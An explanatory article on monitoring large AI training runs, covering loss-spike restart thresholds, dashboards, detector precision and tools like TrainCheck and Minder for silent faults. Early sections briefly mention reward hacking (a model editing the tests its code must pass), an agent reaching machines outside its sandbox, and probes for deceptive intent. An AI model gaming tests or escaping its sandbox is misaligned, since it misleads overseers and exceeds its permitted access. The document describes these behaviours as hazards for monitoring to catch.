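# Monitoring and anomaly detection during large AI training runs: readable signals and opaque detectors

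## What is watched during a training run, and what makes a signal readable

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model does some task well. For the largest language models this takes weeks or months on thousands of processors, and much can go wrong before anyone tries the finished model. Monitoring means recording measurements during training, and anomaly detection means picking out the measurements that call for action. The tools range from a limit on a single number to classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input. They differ in how many problems they catch and in how much an engineer can learn from their alarms.

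### How a large run works

Most of the computing usually goes into pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a vast body of text. In each training step, the model makes predictions for a batch of text, and the software computes the loss, the number that training is meant to lower. For next-token prediction, the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

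The software then computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. The software uses the gradient to shift the parameters slightly in a direction that should lower the loss, and the next step begins. The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries, so it gives the gradient's overall size as a single number.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes six open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters and was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, in 450,000 steps of some 34 million tokens each. About every 250 steps, the software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model and training state from which a run can resume. After a crash, engineers normally restart from the latest checkpoint. If they suspect the trouble began before that checkpoint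 was saved, they return to an older one, which is called a rollback and discards more training.

The processors are mostly graphics chips (GPUs) that work in lockstep, so one broken chip can stop all the others. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) puts the largest current runs at tens of thousands of GPUs. Breakdowns are routine at that size. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours, as cited in *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by the company Lablup on a cluster of 504 GPUs.

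After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning (RL). The model takes actions such as writing code in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), querying a search engine or talking to a simulated user. A program scores the outcome, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A model that pursues a task through a series of such actions is called an agent.

The score is also monitored, but it can be misleading because a model can raise it by reward hacking. This means earning a high score in a way that the task's designers did not intend, for instance by editing the tests that its code should pass. RL can also provide a written record. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and a person or a second model can inspect this chain of thought. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

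### Four hazards

A run can go wrong in at least these ways:

- Optimisation becomes unstable. The usual symptom is a loss spike, a sudden jump of the loss above its recent level. *COPUS* (2026), a paper on batch sizes, recalls that Google's PaLM model had roughly 20 of them, and that engineers rolled back about 100 steps and skipped the triggering data.
- Hardware or software computes wrong results and reports no error. *Training with Confidence* (2025) describes a bug in the training of the language model BLOOM that made parts of the model drift apart across GPUs, undetected for 10 days.
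- The model learns something unwanted, or loses something it had. In *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), further training of the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash lowered its score on OptiBench, a set of optimisation problems, from 63.33 to 58.68 while the loss curve looked healthy.
- An agent does harm while it trains. Given a command line for its exercises, it might use it to reach computers outside the sandbox.

A loss spike can come from unstable optimisation or from a faulty chip. Silent data corruption occurs when a hardware fault produces a wrong result without an error signal. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that the damage may appear later as a loss spike or a failure to converge, or may stay hidden and degrade the final model. Tyagi and colleagues cite Meta, which attributed six interruptions in those 54 days to silent corruption, and Google, which estimated one event every week or two while it trained Gemini.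 *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) adds that many errors come without a message that locates the faulty machine, and that stopping, diagnosing and resuming a job takes from several hours to days.

An agent does harm through its actions, which the loss and gradient norm do not record. Alibaba and OpenAI have built separate, layered alarms for harmful actions.

### Measurement, threshold and explanation

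An alarm needs a measurement and a threshold at which the measurement counts as abnormal. It may also come with an explanation for the person who receives it. Discussions of monitoring often fail to distinguish these three things. A fault that Amazon engineers encountered in 2026 shows why the distinction is useful.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks each part of the training software against a trusted reference, ideally before a long run begins. In one case, the software loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with the rows and columns swapped in a whole group of matrices. The matrices were square, so no shape check caught the swap. The run started at a loss of 17.08, whereas a correct load starts at 1.48. The loss then fell, and the run passed Amazon's tests for whole runs, because those tests check whether training is stable but not how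 high the loss is.

The log recorded the starting loss of 17.08, but the tests had no rule that compared it with the expected 1.48. Even an alarm would have revealed little about the cause, because many loading errors can produce a high starting loss. The cause became clear only after someone read the code that converts the model's files. This was not an isolated case. Of the 61 problems that Amazon's system found in its trials, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of those 32 were in runs that had passed the whole-run tests.

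The simplest threshold is a fixed level, as in the monitor that restarts *K2-Horizon*'s largest run when the loss stays too high. A threshold can also be a rule of thumb that compares current readings with recent ones. For example, *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2025) divides the highest of the last ten loss readings by the average of the earlier ones and treats a ratio above 2.0 as a warning.

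Wen and colleagues derive one of their limits from measured noise. They compute the gradient of one step twice, once in the software under test and once in a reference version, and fail the software when the relative difference exceeds four times the noise level. The difference reached at most 3.44 times the noise in steps without a known defect, and was at least 4.35 times the noise in steps with a known defect that failed the check. The two ranges don't overlap, but the gap is narrow and results partly from how the steps were selected, since the second figure would exclude any defect that stayed below the limit.

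None of these thresholds identifies the cause of a problem. When von Csefalvay's ratio passes 2.0, he advises checking for corrupted data, exploding gradients or memory trouble as possible causes. He would rather watch the whole distribution of gradient values than the norm alone, but he reports that competent practitioners disagree more about how to read those distributions than about almost any other topic.

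Even the plain loss is hard to interpret. *BioMatrix* (2026), a report on two biological language models, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent loss spike and found essentially the same loss on held-out data. Every spike had passed within a few steps without intervention. *COPUS* reports that other developers distinguish narrow spikes, which pass by themselves, from wide ones, which call for a rollback. Some of the spikes in its own runs came when the batch size changed, because the optimiser was still scaling its updates to the earlier, different gradients. An engineer who knows when the batch size changes can interpret those spikes, but a spike of the same shape at another time would mean something else.

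The height of a loss spike is not a reliable sign of lasting harm either. *TrainSDC* points out that some hardware errors with a large immediate effect fade, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage. An intervention can also improve the loss curve while making the run worse. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), excluding as few as 0.2% of tokens, those with the highest loss, from the calculation removed the visible spikes, but the model converged less well. Skipping the batches that triggered the spikes and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed later spikes.

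A complicated system can still produce a signal that a person can check. The driver software of an NVIDIA GPU is far more complex than a loss curve, but it reports many faults as numbered codes, each with a plain meaning and a prescribed response. Code 79, for example, means that the GPU has lost its connection to the host computer, and the remedy is to reboot that computer. The codes do not cover every problem. *From Detection to Recovery* describes machines that slowed down without necessarily emitting a code, which operators noticed only when they compared speeds across sessions. Raw measurements did not fill this gap either, because no single one of the 751 metrics recorded around ten GPU failures was consistently distinctive across types of failure.

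Amazon's system goes further by having a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs, do much of the diagnosis. One run on eight machines stopped because a single operation had requested hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and the log didn't show which one. The agent reproduced the failure on one machine in about three minutes, found the suspect operation in the code and wrote a formula for the memory it would request, given the number and length of the texts in a batch. The formula matched all 16 logged requests exactly. Anyone can redo the multiplication to check this, without knowing why the agent tried one hypothesis before another. Wen and colleagues also have a human reviewer confirm each problem.

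Simplicity is a poor test of readability. A signal is readable if a trained person can state and check its meaning, alarm threshold and likely cause. A detector is opaque if its alarms come from a learned function and the person responding cannot directly check the basis for them. A common example in language model research is a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations to estimate whether some property is present, such as an intention to deceive. Activations are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. A probe may output a single number between 0 and 1, with a threshold that an engineer chose carefully, and the person who gets the alarm may still be unable to tell what set it off.

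### An ordinary dashboard

During most training runs, someone watches a screen of curves. According to von Csefalvay, a popular tool for tracking the further training of a finished model shows the loss on training data, the loss on held-out data and the gradient norm by default. *SLAI T-Rex* describes a fuller screen, which a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute built while adapting another organisation's DeepSeek-V4 models to operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and similar planning problems.

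The dashboard logs two groups of measurements every 500 steps. One covers the health of training: loss, gradient norm, the number of invalid arithmetic results, and the share of the processors' theoretical capacity that the run uses. The other covers what the model can still do: scores on small samples of operations-research problems, a check of the model's code on 200 Python exercises, and a measure of how well it predicts ordinary text from Wikipedia and books, which should show whether it is forgetting general language.

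The team calls the dashboard "an observability layer for human developers" and "not a closed-loop controller", meaning that it does not stop or change the run automatically. Engineers chose the thresholds and decided how to respond. If the quality of the Python code kept declining, for example, a developer might pause training, inspect recent data or change the mixture.

The drop on OptiBench shows why the second group is included. That training run lasted 800 steps on about 50,000 examples, finished without an invalid result and brought the loss down to about 0.079, so nothing in the health curves would have suggested the drop. Meanwhile, the score on another test, which checks the structure of the model's mathematical formulations, rose from 34.26 to 45.94. The team suspects that low-quality examples, which the model had helped generate, amplified its errors. Timing also matters, because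 taking a reading every 500 steps gives only one before an 800-step run ends. In *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) criticize current monitoring signals in general as coarse, noisy, intermittent and of little help in diagnosing faults.

### Scoring a detector

Detectors can be compared on recall, precision and lead time. Recall is the share of real problems that a detector flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are real problems. Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the harm or failure it warns of. A silent fault may begin causing damage long before any alarm, and diagnosis adds further delay. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues report that a fault in BLOOM's training went unnoticed for 10 days and took four more to diagnose and fix.

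AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the probability that a detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.0. Researchers like AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But it also doesn't account for how rare the bad cases are, so it can be misleading when they are rare.

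In an invented example, a run has 240,000 steps, and something goes wrong on 70 of them. (These proportions are realistic, since *K2-Horizon* counts 71 loss spikes in the 240,000 steps of its largest run's second phase, excluding stretches that were later discarded.) A detector has 90% recall and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the normal steps.

| Invented example | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
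| Real problems flagged | 0.90 × 70 | 63 |
| False alarms | 0.001 × 239,930 | about 240 |
| All alarms | 63 + 240 | about 303 |
| Precision | 63 ÷ 303 | about 21% |

Only about one in five of this detector's alarms during the run is real, because bad steps are so rare. In a laboratory test with 1,000 bad steps and 1,000 good ones, the same detector would produce about 900 true alarms and one false one, and its AUROC must be about 0.9 or higher. To make even half of its alarms real during the run, at the same recall, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one normal step in 3,800.

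Whether one in five is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. If each alarm restarts the run from the latest checkpoint, and checkpoints are 250 steps apart, a false alarm wastes about 125 steps on average. The 240 false alarms then waste 30,000 steps, an eighth of the run. If an alarm only sends a message to an engineer, false alarms take up that person's time instead, and the explanation matters as much as the threshold. Dismissing 240 false alarms takes eight hours at two minutes each, but 720 hours at three hours each.

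## K2-Horizon: a loss threshold that restarts the run

During the pre-training of *K2-Horizon*'s largest model, a program could restart the run without an engineer's approval. It used only the training loss and three fixed numbers, so anyone with the log can check by hand whether it should have acted. The design came from the same university's earlier 70-billion-parameter model, which *K2-V2* (2025) describes. Before such programs, engineers handled loss spikes by hand. *COPUS* reports, for example, that the engineers training OPT lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, and then restarted the run.

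### Two tests on the loss

Every 30 minutes, the monitor reads the loss of each step from the last 35 minutes. It looks for a window of consecutive steps that meets two conditions.

| Test | Length of window | Every loss above | Highest loss above | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 10 steps | 0.97 | 1.2 | The run relaunches from a checkpoint |
| Alert | 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.99 | Engineers get a message |

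After a restart flag, the software relaunches the run from the last checkpoint at or before the first flagged step. The run saves a checkpoint at every 250th step, so if the first flagged step is 84,114, it restarts from step 84,000. Consecutive readings overlap by five minutes, so the monitor can catch a window that straddles two of them, as long as ten steps take less than five minutes.

According to *K2-V2*, the lower threshold filters out single noisy steps by requiring the loss to stay high. The upper threshold requires a large spike, so a loss that is high but stable doesn't trigger a restart. The team advises others to "intervene based on spike width, not just height", because a narrow spike rarely justifies the computing time a restart uses. The team had observed that wide spikes sometimes hurt the model's performance on later tests.

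The earlier monitor ran its tests at every step. The K2-Horizon monitor can let a bad stretch run for up to half an hour. This wastes compute but doesn't harm the final model, because the relaunch discards those steps.

### Measuring a spike against its surroundings

The restart test was built for acting, and it is a poor instrument for counting spikes across six models with different loss levels. For that, the team went back over the logs with a robust z-score, which measures how far a loss lies above its recent level in units of its recent noise:

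*z*ₜ = (*y*ₜ − *m*ₜ) / (1.4826 × MADₜ)

Here *y*ₜ is the loss at step *t*, and *m*ₜ is the median loss over a trailing window that covers 1% of the run (thousands of steps for the largest model). MADₜ, the median absolute deviation, is the median of |*y*ₛ − *m*ₛ| over all steps *s* in that window. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise follows a bell curve. The score is robust because a few extreme losses barely change the medians.

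A spike begins when *z* exceeds 5. It ends once *z* has stayed below 2 for three steps in a row, and everything in between counts as one episode.

*K2-Horizon* gives an example from phase 1, the first 210,000 steps of the largest model's pre-training. The loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 and returned on the next step. The jump was about 15 times the typical fluctuation, so one fluctuation was roughly 0.18 ÷ 15 = 0.012. The counting threshold of *z* = 5 therefore corresponds to a loss of about 0.95. The restart test's lower threshold of 0.97 is almost 7 fluctuations above the usual level, and its upper threshold of 1.2 is about 26.

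The jump therefore counts as a clear spike, but it meets neither condition of the restart test. Any ten-step window that contains it also contains nine ordinary losses near 0.89, well under 0.97, and the peak of 1.07 is below 1.2. It doesn't trigger the alert either, because the peak is above 0.99 but the neighbouring steps are below 0.95. Training continued unaffected, so neither a restart nor an alert was needed.

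By contrast, the loss began to climb at step 84,114, rising from about 0.9 to 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps, any ten of which satisfy the restart test, and was still elevated when the run stopped at step 84,547. Under the monitor's rule, the run would have restarted from step 84,000. It resumed from about step 82,000 instead, so an engineer presumably chose to go back further. The loss did not spike when the run repeated the same steps.

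### What the counts can and cannot tell

*K2-Horizon* counts spikes in the training steps that led to the final model separately from spikes on discarded branches, which are the steps dropped when the run returned to a checkpoint. It counts a return as a rollback only if it goes back more than 250 steps.

| Model | Steps | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
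| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 steps |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 steps |
| 36B | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 steps |
| 32B | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 steps |
| 7B | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 steps |
| 3.7B | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 steps |
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 steps |

After a spike, the run usually resumed from the latest checkpoint. The largest model's run restarted from an earlier checkpoint 40 times, 35 of them after a spike. In phase 1, 69% of its spikes were on branches that the team later discarded, compared with 35% in phase 2.

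These figures don't give the monitor's precision or recall, because *K2-Horizon* doesn't list the flags that the monitor raised, and nobody can know whether a spike on a discarded branch would have passed by itself. The discarded counts also include repeats, because a spike that recurs at the same step after each resume is counted each time. The figures do show that the restart rule leaves many spikes alone by design. Half of the phase-1 spikes on the final path lasted four steps or fewer, too short to trigger even the five-step alert. The median phase-1 spike still peaked at about 17 fluctuations, and the largest at about 950.

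Among the smaller models, the 7B and 32B trained on the same batches of text at every step, as did the 3.7B and 36B. But the 7B had 509 spikes in total and the 32B had 105, while the 3.7B had 226 and the 36B had 33. Bad batches alone can't explain these differences, so size, architecture and settings must matter too. That is a reason to doubt the old remedy of skipping the batch that preceded the spike.

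In the K2-Horizon runs that held the learning rate at its peak, spikes also tended to come later than in the team's earlier K2-V2 run. The vast majority of K2-V2's spikes fell in the first 40% of training, compared with 43% to 67% in these runs. The share was 91% for the 0.9B K2-Horizon model, whose learning rate declined over the run as K2-V2's had. The team suspects that the long constant learning rate caused the later spikes, though the runs differed in other ways too. A team that closely monitored only the first third of a run with a constant learning rate would miss a large share of the spikes.

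### Ten steps of warning from the gradient norm

A loss threshold reacts only after the loss has risen. The gradient norm might give an earlier sign, since an oversized gradient can lead to an oversized change in the parameters. *K2-Horizon* tested this with a statistical model of the probability that a spike begins at each step. The model also accounted for the time since the last spike or restart and the number of recent spikes.

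The gradient norm gave a clear signal of a spike only in the last ten steps before it. The odds of a spike rose by a factor of 1.9 in phase 1 and 1.8 in phase 2 for each standard deviation of elevation in the log gradient norm over those steps. Elevations 11 to 100 steps before the spike added nothing measurable. The team doesn't treat even the ten-step rise as an independent warning, because it may already be part of the spike.

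Spikes are rare enough that a factor of 1.8 still leaves the chance of one low. On the final path of phase 2, one began about every 3,400 steps. A gradient norm one standard deviation above normal raises the chance of a spike starting to roughly one in 1,900 per step, and three standard deviations raises it to about one in 580, if the relation holds that far out. An alarm based on this signal would be false far more often than true, and a monitor that reads the log every half hour would usually find that the spike had already started.

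*AdaGC* (2025) found across diverse settings that loss spikes consistently coincide with abrupt changes in the gradient norm. A change that coincides with a spike gives no advance warning of it, but it can trigger a control that acts within the same step. K2-Horizon used the common version of this control, clipping, which scales any gradient with a norm above 1.0 down to a norm of 1.0. Clipping took effect on about 1.5% of steps in phase 1 and 0.5% in phase 2, and the spikes in the table happened despite it.

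*ZClip* (2025) argues that a fixed clipping limit can be too loose late in training. It instead computes a z-score for the gradient norm from running averages of recent steps, and shrinks gradients with abnormal scores. *AdaGC* sets a separate, moving limit for each block of parameters. Both methods try to prevent the spike, so an engineer may never receive an alarm. If they work, that is better than a warning, but it leaves less for a person to investigate.

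### Forty resumes from one checkpoint

Near the end of phase 1, restarting the run repeatedly failed to prevent a loss spike. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from its usual level of about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from the checkpoint at step 199,500, and the loss spiked again almost immediately. Of ten resumes, six reached step 199,538, and in five of those the loss began to spike between steps 199,538 and 199,542.

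A rollback to step 196,000 broke the pattern. The replay from there passed the trouble spot without a spike, and so did four later resumes at step 199,500. New spikes then appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The run resumed from the checkpoint at step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got it past the last of these spikes.

If most of those forty-odd resumes ended in a spike, this one spot accounts for around a fifth of the 184 discarded spikes in phase 1. Forty shallow resumes of at least 20 steps each add up to 800 steps or more, whereas the rollback that fixed the problem, from step 200,520 to step 200,000, discards only 520. Each resume also needed a relaunch.

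The sequence suggests that a checkpoint can look healthy even when the loss is about to spike. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* similarly concludes, from experiments on much smaller models, that sudden spikes come from the parameters or the optimiser's stored state as well as from the data. The monitor's rule picks the nearest checkpoint before the trouble, and the loss just before step 199,500 did not show that this checkpoint was a bad place to restart.

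The monitor may not have triggered every resume. In one attempt, the loss rose above 9 at step 199,540 and the run stopped at step 199,543. The monitor's test requires ten high losses, so a person or another program probably stopped the run. *K2-Horizon*'s counts don't separate automatic resumes from manual ones.

The monitor doesn't limit repeated resumes, which the team says was deliberate. Repeated failures at one step mark the checkpoint as suspect, and an engineer then decides how far to go back. This design has some justification. The decision needs judgement, since the two rollbacks that worked went back 3,500 and 500 steps, and a program could not have chosen between those distances from the loss alone. Retrying also has some chance of working, since one of the six attempts got past step 199,538 without a spike there.

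Still, more than forty resumes is a lot of evidence to collect before someone acts on it. Other suppliers of training software advise against allowing so many. NVIDIA recommends conservative limits on restarts to avoid infinite loops, and Cerebras' *Automatic Job Restart* shows a setting that allows at most three. The Cerebras count returns to zero only when the run saves a new checkpoint, so the attempts from step 200,500 would have reached the limit quickly, because they failed near step 200,520 and the next checkpoint was due at step 200,750.

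Those limits apply to failed jobs in general, and a job that stops permanently leaves the machines idle until somebody responds. Messaging an engineer after the third resume from the same checkpoint would avoid both problems and keep the decision where the K2-Horizon team wanted it.

### When the normal loss changes

The restart thresholds are absolute values that suit a loss near 0.88, the average over the last 2,000 steps of phase 1. Phase 2 used a different mixture of text, and its loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps, 1.01 by step 50,000 and 0.98 over the final 1,000. Some text is harder to predict than other text, so the higher loss doesn't mean the model got worse.

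It does mean that the average loss was above 0.97 at each of these points. With the published thresholds, ordinary training early in phase 2 would have met the restart test's condition of ten high losses nearly all the time, and a single step above 1.2 would then have triggered a restart. The alert test would have gone off almost continuously. *K2-Horizon* warns that the thresholds need retuning when the loss range shifts, but it gives only one set. These thresholds probably belong to the later part of phase 1, and the team probably changed them for phase 2. If it didn't, the monitor was much quicker to raise alerts and restart the run in phase 2 than its description suggests.

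A fixed threshold can also end up too high. After pre-training, the model went through four stages, called mid-training, on more selective data and longer texts, and its loss fell from 0.81 to 0.41. The loss could then double without setting off even the alert.

An alternative is a threshold that moves with the loss, as in OLMo-core, the software for training the open OLMo models. *Source code for olmo_core.optim.skip_step_optimizer* compares each step's loss and gradient norm with those of the previous 128 steps. If either is more than six standard deviations above its mean, the software skips that step's update to the parameters. *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.stability_monitor* uses the same limit but only counts spikes and logs their rate.

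This rule would almost certainly have skipped the update when K2-Horizon's loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07, because the jump was 15 times the usual fluctuation, far above the limit of six. The false alarm would have lost one batch of text. A restart loses up to 250 steps and requires a relaunch, so it makes sense that K2-Horizon restarts only after ten bad steps, while OLMo-core skips an update after one.

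A weakness of the moving threshold is that it adapts quickly to a lasting jump in loss. Each abnormal loss joins the 128 values that define normal and raises both their mean and their standard deviation. If the loss jumps to a new level and stays there, then once *k* of the last 128 losses are at that level, it is at most √((128 − *k*)/*k*) standard deviations above the mean. This is about 6.4 for *k* = 3 and about 5.6 for *k* = 4, which is under the limit. The rule can therefore flag at most four steps of a lasting jump, however large, before it accepts the new level as normal.

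This is partly useful in software that skips updates, because a lasting jump could otherwise stop the model from learning altogether. But it makes the alarm a poor record of lasting damage, whereas K2-Horizon's fixed threshold would keep flagging the new level for as long as it lasted. The robust z-score falls between the two, because its median stays close to the old level until high losses fill about half the window, a thousand steps or more for the largest model.

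The rules differ even more when the loss rises slowly. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* describes small models that trained normally for most of a long run before their loss began to rise steadily and never recovered. A rise spread over thousands of steps may never stand out from the previous 128, but a fixed limit will eventually catch it if the limit is close enough to the normal loss.

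### Harm without a large spike

Marin, an open project that trained a 32-billion-parameter model in 2025, ran into a case that none of these thresholds handles well. Its run had many loss spikes, and at first the loss recovered quickly after each one. The engineers tried several fixes, including tighter clipping and OLMo-style skipping of updates, but none made much difference. Then, after a spike that was tiny in absolute terms, people looking at the curve noticed that the loss had settled slightly above its earlier level and stayed there.

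Skipping the problematic step didn't stop the spikes. The engineers ended them by changing the model in the middle of the run, adding a normalisation inside its attention layers that they had considered unnecessary. The loss caught up within about 6.5 billion tokens and then settled a little lower than before. The useful measurement was the difference between the loss level before and after the spike, rather than the spike's height or width. K2-Horizon's restart test doesn't calculate that difference.

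Marin's loss moved, but K2-Horizon's 3.7B model showed no loss spike when two of its test scores collapsed during the first stage of mid-training. By 20,000 steps into the stage, its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, had dropped by about 28 percentage points, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 15. The largest model had milder drops on two other tests in its last mid-training stage, again without a noticeable change in the loss.

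No setting of the loss thresholds would have caught the drop in the 3.7B model's test score. The loss averages over predictions of individual tokens in the training text, while a test score depends on whether the model produces a complete answer that the scoring program accepts. The two can be only loosely connected. In *K2-V2*, the GSM8K score was unstable during mid-training. *K2-V2* attributes this partly to changes in the format of the model's answers, which the scoring program failed to read, and partly to the mixture of mathematical data. *K2-Horizon* gives no cause for the drop in the 3.7B model.

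It is also not obvious what an engineer should have done about it. Both scores recovered by the next checkpoint the team tested and later exceeded their earlier values. The team usually keeps checkpoints for testing only every 5,000 steps, so rolling back in response to the bad reading could have discarded thousands of steps of training to fix a problem that went away on its own.

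## TrainCheck and Minder: a stated rule and a learned detector for silent faults

Some faults never trip a loss threshold, because the loss keeps falling while the software trains the wrong model or trains the right one too slowly. Silent faults, which produce no error message, are common. Wen and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 fixed bugs in four deep-learning frameworks, of which 24.3% produced wrong results without a crash.

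Two systems from 2025 look for such faults in different ways. TrainCheck, from the University of Michigan, checks whether the training software follows stated rules. Minder, which ByteDance built with university researchers, passes measurements from each machine through small neural networks and looks for a machine that behaves unlike the others.

### Copies that should have been equal

Hugging Face trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs for three and a half months in 2022. The model was too large for one GPU, so the engineers used tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across a group of GPUs. BLOOM's LayerNorm layers, which rescale the values passing through the network, hold less than 1% of the weights and were too small to be worth splitting, so every GPU in a group kept a full copy of them. Those copies stay equal only if they receive the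 same updates.

The updates differed because of a bug in gradient clipping. One function in the optimiser library collected gradients both for computing the gradient norm and for clipping. It should have left out duplicates only when computing the norm, so that each shared parameter counted once. But the code removed them when clipping, so only the first GPU in each group clipped its gradients for the unsplit layers. Whenever clipping took effect, that GPU applied a smaller update to its copy than the other GPUs applied to theirs.

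Each GPU kept computing with its own copy, and the loss looked normal. The problem would have appeared when someone merged the pieces into one file, because a merged model can hold only one version of each layer. The BLOOM engineers found the bug by luck after 10 days, while investigating another error. *Training with Confidence*, the TrainCheck paper, says merging the weights and limiting the damage took nine more days, though its authors' slides give four days for diagnosis and repair.

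The Michigan team reproduced the bug in a small language model. Merging the copies raised the loss on test text by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attribute such silent bugs to the complexity of programs that spread training over many GPUs.

### How TrainCheck arrives at a rule

An engineer who knew about the BLOOM bug could write a rule to catch it, requiring copies of an unsplit layer to be equal on every GPU in the group. Such a rule is an invariant, a relation that holds throughout a healthy run. Few engineers would think of every useful invariant in advance, and the libraries change too fast for handwritten lists. TrainCheck instead infers invariants from programs that people already trust, such as official tutorials and examples.

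1. It runs the trusted program and records function calls and the values of variables, along with their context, such as the step number and the GPU.
2. It proposes relations that fit the record, using a small set of templates. One template requires two values to be equal. Another requires one event to happen inside another, as when the optimiser's update function must actually change the parameters. Others cover the order of calls, their arguments and their outputs.
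3. It searches the whole record for cases where each proposed relation holds and cases where it fails.
4. It looks for a condition that is true in all the cases that hold and false in all the cases that fail. If it finds none, it drops the relation.
5. During a new run, it records only what the surviving rules need and reports any violation together with the relevant records.

A simplified record for BLOOM has three entries. A LayerNorm weight has the value 411977 on both GPU 0 and GPU 1, and part of another layer on GPU 1 has the value 650462. Of the three possible pairs of entries, only the LayerNorm pair matches. Its entries belong to an unsplit parameter, come from different GPUs in the group, and are stored in GPU memory. The entries in the other pairs are also stored in GPU memory, so TrainCheck drops that property from the condition and keeps the other two.

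TrainCheck keeps a relation only if it finds a condition for when the relation holds, so every rule it keeps comes with a statement of where it applies. Finding this condition matters more than how often the relation holds. In the BLOOM data, equality held for only one pair of parameters for every 38 where it failed, so a filter based on frequency would have discarded the rule that catches the bug. Another proposed relation, between whether a value sits in GPU memory and whether it needs a gradient, held 99% of the time but was meaningless, and TrainCheck dropped it for lack of a condition.

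The rule for BLOOM came from a run on two GPUs. The real job would have violated it at the first step where clipping took effect, and the report would have shown the layer, the GPUs and the step. A related rule about the function that collects the gradients leads even closer to the faulty lines of code.

### Twenty errors, and a hundred alarms from one of them

Before building TrainCheck, the team collected 88 silent errors with known causes, 70 of them from GitHub bug reports. User code and training frameworks each caused 32% of the errors, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%. A tool that tests only one component would therefore miss most of these errors. The team selected well-documented cases, so the shares don't measure how common each cause is in practice.

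To test detection, the team reproduced 20 real errors, six from this collection and 14 others. TrainCheck caught 18 within a single training step. It identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close in the other eight. The team compared it with detectors that watched for spikes, trends and outliers in signals such as the loss, and with an existing tool that checks array shapes. Together, these alternatives caught three of the 20 errors according to the slides, but two according to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). TrainCheck also found six previously unknown bugs in popular libraries.

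The slides report a false-positive rate below 2% across 63 training programs, but a low rate can still leave many false alarms. In one of the reproduced errors, the optimiser didn't have the model's actual parameters, so training made no progress. TrainCheck raised 100 alarms, of which 52 were true and 48 false. Of the true alarms, 33 were raised because the optimiser's update routine never ran, and 17 because an update changed nothing. Of the false ones, 26 were raised because the program never called ReLU, a common mathematical function that this model doesn't use. The rule that expected ReLU came from an example that trained a different kind of network.

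Precision was only 52%, but the developers dismissed the 48 false alarms quickly because each one included the rule it was based on. A person can dismiss an alarm about a missing ReLU in seconds. Without the rule, each false alarm might have needed an investigation.

TrainCheck detects violations of correct behaviour, so it misses poor choices that break no rule, such as a badly chosen learning rate. If a bug is present in all the examples it learns from, it may also learn the buggy behaviour as normal. Checking 100 rules slows training by up to 11%. Over BLOOM's three and a half months, an 11% slowdown would add nearly 12 days, which is longer than the bug went unnoticed. Engineers can reduce the slowdown by recording less often. Copies that have drifted apart stay apart, so comparing them every hundredth step would catch the BLOOM bug almost as well.

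### Why no single measurement finds a faulty machine

A job at ByteDance has about two hardware or software faults a day, and one bad machine can stall more than a thousand others. Engineers used to get an alert only after a job had stopped, and then took over half an hour on average, and sometimes days, to find the machine. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues) describes a job on 128 machines in which a data link inside one machine slowed down. That machine's network card filled up and sent a surge of pause requests. Traffic fell across the whole job, and several teams spent 40 minutes searching for the fault.

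A limit on pause requests would have caught that fault immediately but would miss most others. The team reviewed seven months of faults and counted how often each measurement looked abnormal on the faulty machine.

| Fault | Share of all faults | CPU use abnormal | GPU use abnormal | Pause requests abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error | 38.9% | 80.0% | 65.7% | 8.6% |
| Error in running a GPU program (CUDA) | 14.6% | 61.9% | 57.1% | 19.0% |
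| Slowed link inside a machine | 6.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 100% |
| Machine unreachable | 6.0% | 47.4% | 63.2% | 0.0% |
| Lost network card | 5.7% | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |

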